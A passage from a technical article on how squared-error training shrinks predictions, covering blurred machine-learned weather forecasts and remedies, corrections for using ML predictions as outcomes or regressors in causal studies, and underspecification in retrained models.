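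Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the software's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. It found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for need. Like the billing codes in the stroke study, it includes a condition only after somebody has diagnosed it. If Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed when they are ill, a model trained on this label will still underestimate how much care they need.

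## Weather forecasts that blur to lower their error

Weather models are trained on the recorded weather itself, not a proxy for it. Models trained to minimise squared error still produce storms that are too weak and winds that are too smooth, and the problem worsens the further ahead they forecast.

### Training on past weather

A conventional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of physics forward in time. A learned model is instead trained on past records to predict the next state from the current one. Most developers train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics model.

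GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It predicts 83 quantities, such as wind and temperature at different heights, at about a million points around the globe. Training compares each of these 86 million numbers with the recorded value at the same place and time, squares the differences and takes a weighted average. For longer forecasts, the model runs repeatedly on its own output, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

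Learned models do very well on this score. ECMWF put AIFS Single, a learned model trained on squared error, into operation on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS Single outperforms ECMWF's physics model for the vast majority of variables and lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks).

### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s in one of four grid cells, and nothing in the current weather indicates which. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell has an error of 20 m/s in the cell where the storm occurs and another of 20 m/s in the cell where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over the four cells.

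| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Full storm in one cell | 600 |
| No storm | 400 |
| 5 m/s in every cell | 300 |

Omitting the storm scores better than guessing its position, and forecasting a 5 m/s rise in all four cells scores best. This forecast is the regression function, because 5 m/s is the average rise in each cell. But it matches no possible outcome, since the wind will rise by 20 m/s in one cell and not at all in the others.

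### Blurring in the power spectrum

One can write any weather map as a sum of waves, with wavelengths from thousands of kilometres down to the grid spacing. The power spectrum gives the share of the map's variance at each wavelength. Blurring a map leaves the long waves almost unchanged but flattens the short ones, so a blurred map's spectrum has less power at short wavelengths.

In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared the spectra of ten learned models with ERA5 on 30 start dates across all seasons. One day ahead, the models had close to the right power at nearly all wavelengths. By day 5, the seven trained on squared error had lost half their power at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 the loss had reached wavelengths of about 1,300 km. The three trained on other objectives largely kept their power.

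This blurring is the shrinkage derived earlier for a single outcome, applied to each wavelength separately. Garg and colleagues prove that the power missing from the best squared-error forecast equals the variance that cannot be predicted from the starting state. Subich and colleagues observed the shrinkage during the training of a GraphCast model. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the model first flattened its waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Throughout, the ratio of forecast to true amplitude stayed close to the correlation between the forecast and the truth.

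The ten models also differ in architecture and data, so the comparison between the groups is not a controlled experiment. The best-matched pair is AIFS and its ensemble version, AIFS-ENS, which have the same type of network, size and data sources but were trained with different scores. Of the two, only AIFS lost the power. One of the seven squared-error models, FengWu, had too much power by day 15 rather than too little.

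### Why small features suffer most

Garg and colleagues represent a weather feature as a wave of amplitude A with ℓ crests around the globe. If the forecast has the right shape but sits at an angle Δ from the true position, as measured from the Earth's centre, the average squared error is

A²[1 − cos(ℓΔ)] ≈ ½A²ℓ²Δ²

For small displacements, the penalty therefore grows with the square of ℓ. They compare a convective system, such as a cluster of thunderstorms, with ℓ = 200 and a planetary wave with ℓ = 5. The penalty for a 50 km displacement is (200/5)² = 1,600 times as large for the convective system. This approximation is a little rough because 50 km is a quarter of the convective system's 200 km wavelength, and the exact formula gives a ratio of about 1,300.

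Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of ½A². Misplacing it gives a larger error once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, which is 33 km for the convective system and about 1,300 km for the planetary wave. Garg and colleagues put the threshold at about half a wavelength, but there the forecast has crests where the actual wave has troughs, and the error is already four times that of leaving the wave out.

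### Scoring amplitude and position separately

At each wavelength, let a be the forecast's amplitude, b the true amplitude and c the correlation between the two patterns, which falls when features are in the wrong place. The squared error is then

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The second term is the penalty for position, and a model can reduce it by shrinking a. In January 2025, Subich and colleagues proposed replacing ab in that term with the larger of a² and b²:

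(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

If a is below b, the second term doesn't depend on a, so shrinking the forecast only increases the first term. In the earlier shrinkage example, where b = 1 and c = 0.6, cutting the amplitude from 1 to 0.6 lowered the squared error by a fifth, but it raises the new loss by a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.96.

They continued GraphCast's training with this loss for about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a model of this size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. The effective resolution of its five-day forecasts, roughly the shortest wavelength the model represents realistically, had been 1,250 km. After the new training, they put the effective resolution of longer forecasts at 160 km. The two figures use different criteria. The first is the wavelength at which the forecast has lost a quarter of the power, and the second is the wavelength at which it starts to have too much.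 The forecasts did become sharper, but the ratio of the two figures, about eight, would overstate the measured improvement.

The same extra training with ordinary squared error left the forecasts blurred, so the sharpening came from the new loss rather than the extra training. With the new loss, forecast tropical cyclones were stronger and no longer showed the original model's growing bias toward weak storms, while their position errors stayed the same. The new loss improved rainfall forecasts only slightly at long lead times and made them worse at short ones. Rain is patchy and never negative, so waves describe it poorly.

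### Tests at the Met Office

In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tried this loss on a model that Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute are developing. The loss restored much of the missing power and raised the root mean squared error by only a few percent. The increase was probably small because short wavelengths hold little of the total variance. In forecasts of Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022, the model trained on squared error badly underestimated the peak winds. The retrained model came closer, although both models forecast too high a central pressure.

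Minimising squared error also lowers the forecast wind speed when the direction is uncertain. If the true speed is v and the forecast direction is off by an angle δ, the forecast speed with the lowest squared error is v cos δ. For a direction error of 45°, that is 29% below the true speed. Dunstan and colleagues scored speed and direction separately and gave speed five times the weight of direction. The slow bias shrank, but direction became less accurate in strong winds, and the model still produced too few of the highest speeds.

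The spectrum can also be misleading. FastNet's forecasts contained a faint honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal mesh and added false power at short wavelengths. For some variables, a score based on the spectrum improved at longer lead times because this false power offset the power lost to blurring. Penalising errors in the differences between neighbouring points removed the pattern but raised the squared error, and a five-day forecast of Storm Ciarán put the storm's centre too far west. A final model that combined all three changes had about the same squared error as the original and kept most of the gains in realism.

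### Matching detail place by place

The waves in a power spectrum extend across the whole map, so a loss based on them can correct the total amount of fine detail without putting it in the right places. In *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) instead used wavelets, which are short ripples that each have a particular location, size and orientation. Like Subich and colleagues' loss, theirs scores amplitude and pattern separately, and it does so for each size and for six orientations.

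They trained three versions of a FastNet model that forecasts the United Kingdom on a 1.5 km grid and the rest of the world on a grid of about 31 km. One version used squared error, one used the wave-based loss for the UK region, and one used wavelets. They tested the squared-error and wavelet models against weather station observations throughout 2023. The squared-error model usually had slightly lower error at the station's exact location, most clearly for rain. The wavelet model generally did better, especially for wind, when the score included surrounding grid points and so tolerated small displacements.

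The wavelet model also had the most realistic spectra and came closest to the observed amounts of heavy rain, but all three versions underestimated the heaviest rain. The wavelet model's lead over the wave-based model may be partly due to training, since the wavelet model used its loss from the start, while the wave-based model switched from squared error partway through.

### Training for a range of outcomes

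Many weather services already run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same time that differ slightly in their starting states or in the model's physics. A learned ensemble can keep each forecast sharp and represent uncertainty about a storm's position by putting the storm in different places across the forecasts.

Training such a model requires a score for the whole set. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

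CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

Suppose the wind at one point will be either 0 or 20 m/s, with equal probability. If every ensemble member forecasts 10, the CRPS is 10 − 0 = 10. If half forecast 0 and half forecast 20, it is 10 − 5 = 5. Squared error averaged over the members gives the opposite ranking, with 100 for the blurred ensemble and 200 for the realistic one. The expected CRPS is lowest when the ensemble's distribution matches the true probabilities.

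ECMWF's AIFS-ENS is trained on a version of the CRPS. It went into operation on 1 July 2025, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), and its resolution is about 28 km, according to *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026). *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains that all members start from the same state during training, so the model has to produce the spread itself. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 is also trained on the CRPS, and some of its available forecasts start from ECMWF's operational data.

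DeepMind's GenCast forecasts weather with diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a weather map remains. Training uses squared error at each step, but the maps are not blurred, because the squared error applies to the removal of noise and each forecast is one draw from the possible outcomes. Squared error blurs a forecast only when the model must give a single prediction of the future weather.

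A forecast can have a realistic spectrum and still be physically unrealistic in other ways. Garg and colleagues checked whether large-scale winds mostly rotated, as they do in the real atmosphere, instead of spreading apart or converging. AIFS-ENS scored only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly because of the noise it uses to make its ensemble members differ. Atlas, a diffusion model from NVIDIA, kept its spectral power through day 15, but the relationship between its winds and pressure gradually became less realistic.

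Sharper forecasts also do not necessarily make a better ensemble. Subich and colleagues grouped successive forecasts for the same moment into makeshift ensembles. At five days, extra training with their loss improved the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the large-scale pressure pattern by 4.6%. The same amount of extra training on absolute error improved it by 4.4%, even though it left the forecasts blurred.

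### When the blurred forecast is the right one

The smooth field is the right forecast for someone who wants the expected value at each point. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that such a forecast mutes extremes because its target is the average, not because the model is defective. They consider it unfair to compare the forecast with a single run of a physics model, which shows one possible course of the weather.

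I think this defence is correct, but it covers fewer uses than it might seem. A user who needs the average of some other quantity cannot always calculate it from the average weather. The energy carried by wind, for example, rises with the cube of its speed. If the wind will be 0 or 20 m/s with equal probability, the average speed is 10 m/s, but the average energy is four times what a steady 10 m/s wind would carry.

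Warnings require the probability of crossing a dangerous threshold, which the expected value does not give. Calculations that depend on differences between neighbouring points need realistic fine detail, as do some systems that take a forecast as input, for example to steer a physics model or combine it with new observations. A single sharpened forecast can supply that detail, but estimating the probability of an extreme requires an ensemble or a model that predicts probabilities directly.

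### The record on extremes

In 2026, Zhang and others tested three learned models that give single forecasts, including GraphCast, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much. The underestimation grew with the size of the record, which Zhang and others took as a sign that learned models cannot extrapolate to unprecedented weather.

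Van Velthoven and colleagues object that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern when judged only on cases that turned out extreme. In the shrinkage example, the average shortfall grows from 1.28 for outcomes two standard deviations above average to 1.92 for outcomes three above. A growing shortfall is therefore weak evidence about extrapolation. The shortfall still matters, whatever its cause, to a user who relies on the single forecast for warnings.

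Ensembles provide a fairer test. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). The table shows the improvement over ECMWF's physics ensemble three days ahead. For records hotter than every member's forecast, it shows the range of improvement across lead times of up to five days.

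| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics | – | 39–45% |

The physics ensemble missed so many records partly because its members were too similar. Statistically correcting its average and spread reduced its misses to the level of the learned models, but its Brier score was still worse than theirs.

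These results use the starting states of ECMWF's own forecasts as the truth. Those states and ERA5 often differ on where records were broken. ERA5 has about 623,000 record cases for the year and ECMWF's starting states have 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned models' scores were much closer to the physics ensemble's and sometimes worse. Measured against data from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, but by less. WeatherNext 2 improved the three-day Brier score by 10%, and GenCast improved it by 7%.

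Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using a form of the CRPS that counts only values beyond the previous record. Against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at lead times from two to ten days. For heat at two days, however, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from cases where no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms than the physics ensemble but was hardly better when a record was broken.

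Heat is also a weak test of blurring. Subich and colleagues found almost no blurring in GraphCast's temperatures near the ground, probably because they depend strongly on elevation, which the model receives as an input. GraphCast's surface winds, however, were clearly too weak. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same contrast when they re-examined single forecasts for 2020. For record temperatures, either the learned models or ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast had smaller errors, depending on which dataset was taken as the truth. For record winds, the physics forecast had smaller errors with either dataset.

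Learned ensembles recover some of this loss. Three of the four improved on the physics ensemble by 16% to 19% for wind records two days ahead. Two of those three were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble ten days ahead for winds far beyond the old record. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, did worse on wind records at every lead time. Wessel and colleagues consider it an open question whether learned models can forecast extreme rain and tropical cyclones beyond the historical record.

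## Predictions that replace measurements in later studies

Researchers in economics, medicine and political science often use predictions in later studies as if they were measurements. For example, household surveys are expensive, but satellite images cover every village. A researcher can train a model on the surveyed villages to predict wealth from the images, apply it to the other villages, and use the predictions to test whether an aid programme made people richer. The target is then the programme's effect, and a model that predicts wealth well can still fail to detect most of it.

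### Two forms of calibration

Suppose village wealth has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model trained on squared error predicts it with an R² of 0.36. The model's predictions can agree with the truth on average in two ways:

- Prediction-calibrated: among villages with the same prediction, true wealth averages to that prediction.
- Outcome-calibrated: among villages with the same true wealth, the predictions average to that wealth.

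Minimising squared error gives predictions that are prediction-calibrated but, because of shrinkage, not outcome-calibrated. Only a perfect model is calibrated in both ways. In this example, villages with a true wealth of 70 get an average prediction of only 57.2.

### How much of an effect survives

Now suppose a programme raises wealth by 10 points, from 45 in the untreated villages to 55 in the treated ones. The predictions average 48.2 and 51.8, so the estimated effect is 3.6 points, or 36% of the true effect.

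Lee and Chen prove this result assuming that treated and untreated villages with the same true wealth have the same average prediction. This means the programme may change the prediction only by changing wealth. The slope of 0.36 must also be the same in the trial as in the training data.

With the same model and the same R², other conditions give other answers:

| How the programme works | Effect found (true effect 10) |
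|---|---|
| It changes the prediction only by changing wealth | 3.6 |
| It changes wealth only by changing the model's inputs | 10 |
| It changes wealth but none of the model's inputs | 0 |

Comparing predictions reveals the full effect when the treatment affects the outcome only through the inputs. Early test results in a medical trial might come close to this, if a drug prolongs life only by improving them. Satellite images are different, because wealth changes what the image shows and not the other way round. A programme can also change the inputs directly. If it pays for metal roofs, which the model treats as a sign of wealth, predicted wealth will rise even if nobody becomes richer.

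*Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) surveyed papers in leading economics journals that used satellite or similar data as outcomes. Half of those papers compared average predictions between groups. In a reanalysis of a programme that paid Indian farmers not to burn their crop residue, Rambachan and colleagues estimated that comparing average predictions understated the programme's effect by 47%.

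### An accurate model that finds nothing

A model can predict people's consumption well by learning which neighbourhoods are rich. A cash transfer raises consumption but does not change where people live, so the predictions stay the same. The condition for finding 36% does not hold here, because recipients tend to live in poorer neighbourhoods than non-recipients with the same consumption, so the model predicts lower consumption for them.

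Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, distinguishes among a model's ability to predict fixed differences between people, its ability to track changes over time, and its response to treatment. Only the response to treatment determines how much of the effect a study finds. In Reich's simulated population, the standard deviation is 1,400 for fixed differences and 600 for changes over time. A study using a model that perfectly predicts the fixed differences and nothing else finds none of the effect, even though the model's R² is 0.84. If the model instead tracks only the changes, including those due to treatment, the study finds the whole effect with an R² of 0.16.

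The problem also arises in practice. Reich cites a cash transfer study by Aiken and others (2025) in which the effect appeared in the measured outcomes but not in outcomes predicted by machine learning.

Reich proposes checking the model by measuring untreated people twice and regressing the change in each person's prediction on the change in their measured outcome. A slope near zero suggests that the model tracks only fixed differences between people. If the model responds to changes caused by treatment as it does to ordinary changes, dividing the estimated treatment effect by this slope corrects the estimate.

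That assumption is a conjecture, which Reich illustrates only with synthetic data. Survey error can also distort the check. If half the variance in measured changes is survey noise, a model that predicts true changes perfectly has a slope of 0.5, and the correction would double an effect that was already right.

### Stretching the predictions

When the programme changes the prediction only through wealth, the analyst can undo the shrinkage. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, want one team to publish a corrected wealth map for many other teams to use, which they call "one map, many trials". They trained a neural network on satellite images of about 69,000 survey clusters across Africa, each with 20 to 30 households. On clusters not used in training, its R² was about 0.75, and regressing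 its predictions on true wealth gave a slope of 0.79.

Their simpler correction assumes that

prediction = k × true wealth + m + noise

The analyst estimates k and m on held-out surveys, then subtracts m from each prediction and divides the result by k. With k = 0.79, an apparent effect of 7.9 points becomes 10 points after this correction.

Lee and Chen's outcome-calibrated regression constrains the fit so that the slope of the predictions on the truth is 1. For a linear model with an intercept, this stretches the ordinary least-squares predictions away from their average by a factor of 1/R². It is therefore almost the same as dividing by k, except that it estimates k from the training data. With many predictors, the training R² is too high, so the stretch will be too small on new data.

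The stretch also multiplies the squared error by 1/R². In Lee and Chen's simulations, the error rose from 0.25 to 0.30 when R² was about 0.83, and from 0.99 to 3.01 when it was about 0.33.

Stretching the predictions does not restore the lost precision either. With an R² of 0.36, a trial that uses them still needs about 2.8 times as many villages to detect an effect as one that measures true wealth. Lee and Chen also simulated a later study that used the predictions, but they generated the model's inputs independently of the outcome. The corrected estimates averaged close to the true value of 0.5 in most settings, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 3.3, so a single estimate would have been almost useless.

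### Tweedie's formula

The other correction from Pettersson and colleagues uses a formula for recovering a hidden value from a noisy reading. If the reading z equals the hidden value plus normal noise with variance σ², then

average hidden value at z = z + σ² × (slope of the log density of readings at z)

The density describes how common each reading is. Above its peak the density falls, so its slope is negative and the formula lowers the reading. This corrects for the upward noise that high readings tend to include, as in the optimiser's curse. If readings are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope of the log density at z is −z. With a noise variance of 0.36, a reading of 2 becomes 2 − 0.36 × 2 = 1.28.

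Pettersson and colleagues treat the prediction as a noisy measurement of k times true wealth. They use Tweedie's formula to estimate that product, then divide by k to estimate wealth. They prove that the resulting estimate of the treatment effect is unbiased if they estimate the density of the predictions separately for the treated and untreated groups.

In their tests, however, they set k to 1 to isolate the contribution of the density term. By their formula, this should leave the estimated effect in a randomised trial unchanged, because the slope of the log density averages zero within each group. According to their appendix, they estimated the density term from the training data instead. Their good results therefore probably come from a different correction from the one their proofs cover.

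The simulation used 51 known effects between −2 and 2 and a model whose R² was about 0.5. The slope in the table comes from regressing the estimated effects on the true ones.

| Method | Slope | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Training loss that penalises shrinkage | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% new labels | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Dividing by k | 1.008 | 0.05 |
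| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The uncorrected slope is close to R², as the theory predicts. The training loss, which Ratledge and others proposed in 2022, adds a penalty based on the fifth of the outcome range with the largest average error. It worked much better on the African data, where it raised the slope of predictions on true wealth from 0.79 to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

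Pettersson and colleagues also compared places with and without aid projects, for 29 combinations of funder and sector. The true effects are unknown, so they used the differences in surveyed wealth as the standard. The uncorrected predictions already reproduced these differences with a slope of 0.958, and Tweedie's correction raised the slope to 0.998.

Dividing by 0.79 would have overcorrected, giving a slope of about 1.21. The treated places were up to 27 points richer than the others, probably because of where funders build rather than what the projects achieved. If satellite images show most of what distinguishes those places, the predictions need little correction. The test therefore shows that the map recovers differences between places, which is easier than recovering the effect of a programme.

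### Using a stable sensor

Rambachan and colleagues correct the comparison by assuming that a burned field produces the same range of satellite readings in the trial as in the older data that link readings to ground checks.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the basic calculation is a division. Suppose a satellite flags 80% of burned fields and 20% of unburned ones, so burning raises the chance of a flag by 60 percentage points. If payments to farmers reduce the share of flagged fields from 50% to 38%, researchers can calculate, without visiting any field in the trial, that the payments reduced burning by 12/60, or 20 percentage points.

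This again divides by the slope of the prediction on the truth, but the full method also handles complex readings and outcomes with many values. It allows burning to be more common in the trial than in the older data, and the payments to work better or worse there. It also offers a partial test of its assumptions, because different summaries of the same images should give the same effect. In an application to household poverty in India, its estimates were close to those from measured outcomes.

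### Prediction-powered inference

A researcher who can measure some outcomes in the new study needs fewer assumptions about the model. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, estimates an average in three steps:

1. Predict the outcome for every village and take the average, say 50.
2. Survey a random sample, say 100 villages, and calculate the average prediction error there. Suppose the predictions are 3 points too high.
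3. Subtract the error to get 47.

The result is unbiased even if the model is poor, because the random sample provides an estimate of the model's average error. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976.

Low squared error is useful here because the precision of the estimate depends on how much the prediction errors vary. With an R² of 0.36, the errors have a standard deviation of 16, so combining the predictions with 100 surveys gives a standard error of 1.6, compared with 2.0 for the surveys alone. Stretching the predictions to make them outcome-calibrated would raise the standard error to 2.7, worse than using only the surveys, unless the analyst also gave the predictions less weight.

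### When one correction cancels

The method can fail when a researcher compares two groups. In the example, the predictions are 3.2 points too low for treated villages (51.8 against 55) and 3.2 points too high for untreated ones (48.2 against 45). A researcher who pools the surveys from both groups calculates one average error and subtracts it from each group's average prediction. Subtracting the same number from both averages doesn't change the difference between them, so the estimated effect stays at 3.6.

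Mozer proves that the remaining bias equals the difference between the two groups' average errors. Adding surveys makes the estimate of the pooled error more precise but does not reduce this bias. Calculating a separate correction for each group removes the bias and restores the averages to 55 and 45. With 100 surveys in each group, the standard error of the effect is about 2.3, compared with 2.8 for surveys alone.

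Mozer warns that language models used as graders are especially prone to such differences. A writing course may lead students to write more structured essays, which a language model may score more or less reliably than essays by students who did not take it. The provider may also update the model partway through a study, so that errors measured on one version do not apply to the next.

### Predictions as explanatory variables

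Sometimes the prediction replaces an input, as when a researcher uses predicted wealth to explain school attendance. A wealth map corrected for use as an outcome is then unsuitable, because this use requires prediction-calibrated values. Suppose each extra point of true wealth goes with one extra percentage point of attendance. Prediction-calibrated values give the correct slope of 1, provided that the model's inputs have no other link to attendance. Stretching the same predictions to make them outcome-calibrated reduces the slope to 0.36.

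Many predictions also contain noise of their own. A language model may score the same speech differently when the wording of the prompt changes slightly, and such noise flattens the slope. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose a correction that needs no new measurements:

1. Split the documents at random into an analysis half and an instrument half.
2. Match each document in the analysis half to the most similar one in the other half.
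3. Predict the quantity of interest for both documents.
4. Divide the covariance of the outcome with the match's prediction by the covariance of the two predictions.

If noise makes up half the variance of the predictions, the ordinary slope is half the true one. The two predictions in a matched pair share a signal but have independent noise, so their covariance comes only from the signal, and dividing by it instead of by the variance gives the true slope.

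In simulations with a true slope of −2, 20,000 documents and moderate noise, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.68 to 0.17. When all documents shared a model error, the typical error fell only from 1.01 to 0.92. The correction therefore does little to fix a model that consistently makes the same error on a certain kind of text. With 5,000 documents and little noise, it did worse than no correction because imperfect matches added more error than they removed.

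Canen and Enamorado reanalysed a study of German state parliaments, where speeches on topics more typical of women received less applause. The correction made this relationship 38% stronger. In a study of Chinese firms' spending on poverty relief, the correction raised the estimated effect of political risk from 0.016 to 0.021. The new estimate had a standard error of 0.007, so the increase could be due to chance. Both changes fit the theory, but nobody knows the true values.

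### What to check before correcting

A correction estimated on the wrong sample can leave most of the bias in place. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a set of checks and a software package that Meta uses before it relies on predicted outcomes. The first check is whether the labelled cases represent the population. Later checks cover individual predictions, then averages or effects, and finally whether the relationship between prediction and outcome is stable across earlier studies or periods.

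One case involved estimating how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a review queue full of accounts already flagged as suspicious. Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality, so they are approximate.

| Estimate | Share of scams |
|---|---|
| Expert labels, unweighted | 31.9% |
| Predictions alone | 13.9% |
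| Predictions with prediction-powered correction | 10.7% |
| Expert labels, reweighted to match all accounts | 3.0% |

The correction moved the estimate in the right direction but left it more than three times as high as the reweighted figure. The reweighted figure is uncertain because a few accounts carried very large weights. If 10 of 1,000 labels have a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1, the sample is about as informative as 39 equally weighted labels. Darmon and colleagues rejected all three sets of predictions they tested.

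In another case, individual predictions were poor, but the experimental effects estimated from them were usable. Meta wanted to predict an outcome related to customers' failure to pay, which takes more than 60 days to observe. Across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, regressing the measured effects on the predicted ones gave a slope of 0.98, and the two had the same direction in 23 of the comparisons. Meta now uses the predictions to decide whether an effect is positive, but not to measure its size.

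Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting an estimate with prediction-powered inference lowers its squared error only if the bias exceeds the standard deviation of the prediction errors divided by the square root of the number of labels. With 100 village surveys, that threshold is 1.6 points. But the researcher has to estimate the bias from the same surveys, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so skipping the correction whenever the bias looks small can leave a real bias that the confidence interval doesn't account for.

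### Which methods need new measurements

| Method | Outcomes measured in the new study | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by k, or outcome-calibrated regression | None | Treatment changes the prediction only through the outcome, with the same slope as before |
| Tweedie's correction, as proved | None | The same, with normal noise of constant variance |
| Reich's correction | None, but two earlier rounds on untreated people | The model responds to treatment as it does to ordinary changes |
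| Rambachan and colleagues' method | None | The same outcome produces the same range of readings in both samples |
| Prediction-powered inference, corrected by group | A sample from each group | The sample is random or correctly weighted |
| Split-sample correction | None | Similar documents have independent errors |

The split-sample correction applies to explanatory variables, and the other methods in the table apply to outcomes. A researcher who can survey some villages in both groups can also test the methods that need no new outcomes by comparing their estimates with that of prediction-powered inference. With 100 surveys in each group, this test would often fail to detect a discrepancy smaller than about 4.5 points, nearly half of the 10-point effect in the example.

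## Checking a model when the true relationship is unknown

A researcher who uses predicted wealth can survey a few villages and measure the error. Someone who forecasts an epidemic or estimates the effect of a price change often has no true values to check against. They can still test whether the data determine the part of the model they care about, and whether the model behaves as a correct one must.

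### Models that fit equally well

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a problem is underspecified, many models can be equally accurate, and details nobody meant to matter, such as random starting values, can determine which one the user gets.

Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, D the average number of days a person stays infectious, and S/N the share of the population still susceptible. The number of infected people, I, then changes each day by

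βI × S/N − I/D

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of infection. Early data can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 equally well. With R = βD, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, which is 30% for the longer infection and 1.5% for the shorter one.

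D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so the model family was correct. Yet parameters that fitted the early infections identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of D determined which parameters the fit returned. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish between these parameters far better than more early case counts.

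Genetic risk scores show the same problem in real data. These are usually linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. Many variants are almost interchangeable as predictors, so analysts group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The scores had similar errors on new British participants, but their errors varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, so choosing the best score on British data gave little help in finding one that predicted well for non-British participants.

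They also analysed a network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. In the limit of large networks and datasets, two networks with different draws of those weights have the same error on ordinary data. Yet a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple one network's error and leave the other's almost unchanged. The shift was designed to harm one particular network, so the result shows that networks with equal error can respond this differently, but not how often they do.

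### Retraining and comparing

To look for underspecification in a model of their own, an analyst can follow the procedure D'Amour and colleagues used:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.
2. Confirm that the copies have nearly equal held-out error.
3. Run each copy through stress tests, which are tests of behaviour that the intended use requires.
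4. Compare the spread of results, and check whether held-out error predicts which copies do well.

A stress test can compare errors across subgroups, measure error under new conditions, or change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If every retrained copy fails in the same way, the fault probably lies in the data or the model family, as with the billing codes in the stroke study. If the copies differ, some may already be good enough, and the analyst needs a way to identify them. Retraining finds only models that the training procedure tends to return, so it can miss others that fit equally well.

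A long run is a natural stress test for learned simulators of physical systems. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) retrained its models with a second seed. On one system, the two copies of a model had one-step errors of 0.00022 and 0.00021, but their long-run errors differed notably. *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations* (2026) trained two networks with different starting weights on the same sharp steps, then tested both on a smooth wave. One simulation blew up within a few time steps, while the other stayed stable.

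Longer training can widen such differences. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) trained four copies of a climate model. Their error over five simulated years stopped changing by the 20th pass through the data, but their worst temperature error over 81 years grew with further training and exceeded 1.5 °C in two copies by the 120th pass. A later fine-tuning stage was stable for all four copies, and the finished models ran for 1,000 simulated years without drifting.

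### Searching for alternatives on purpose

Changing the random seed may produce models that all rely on the same features. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead train several models together and penalise them for being alike. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, which describe how each prediction responds to small changes in the inputs.

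Suppose the outcome is 10x₁, and x₂ almost always equals x₁ in the training data. Then 10x₁, 10x₂ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ all predict well. The gradients of 10x₁ and 10x₂ are at right angles, so that pair has a penalty of 0, while 10x₁ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ have a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore favours the first pair, which shows that the data leave it unclear which input matters. Image models could avoid the penalty by responding differently to pixel patterns that never occur, so Teney and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary.

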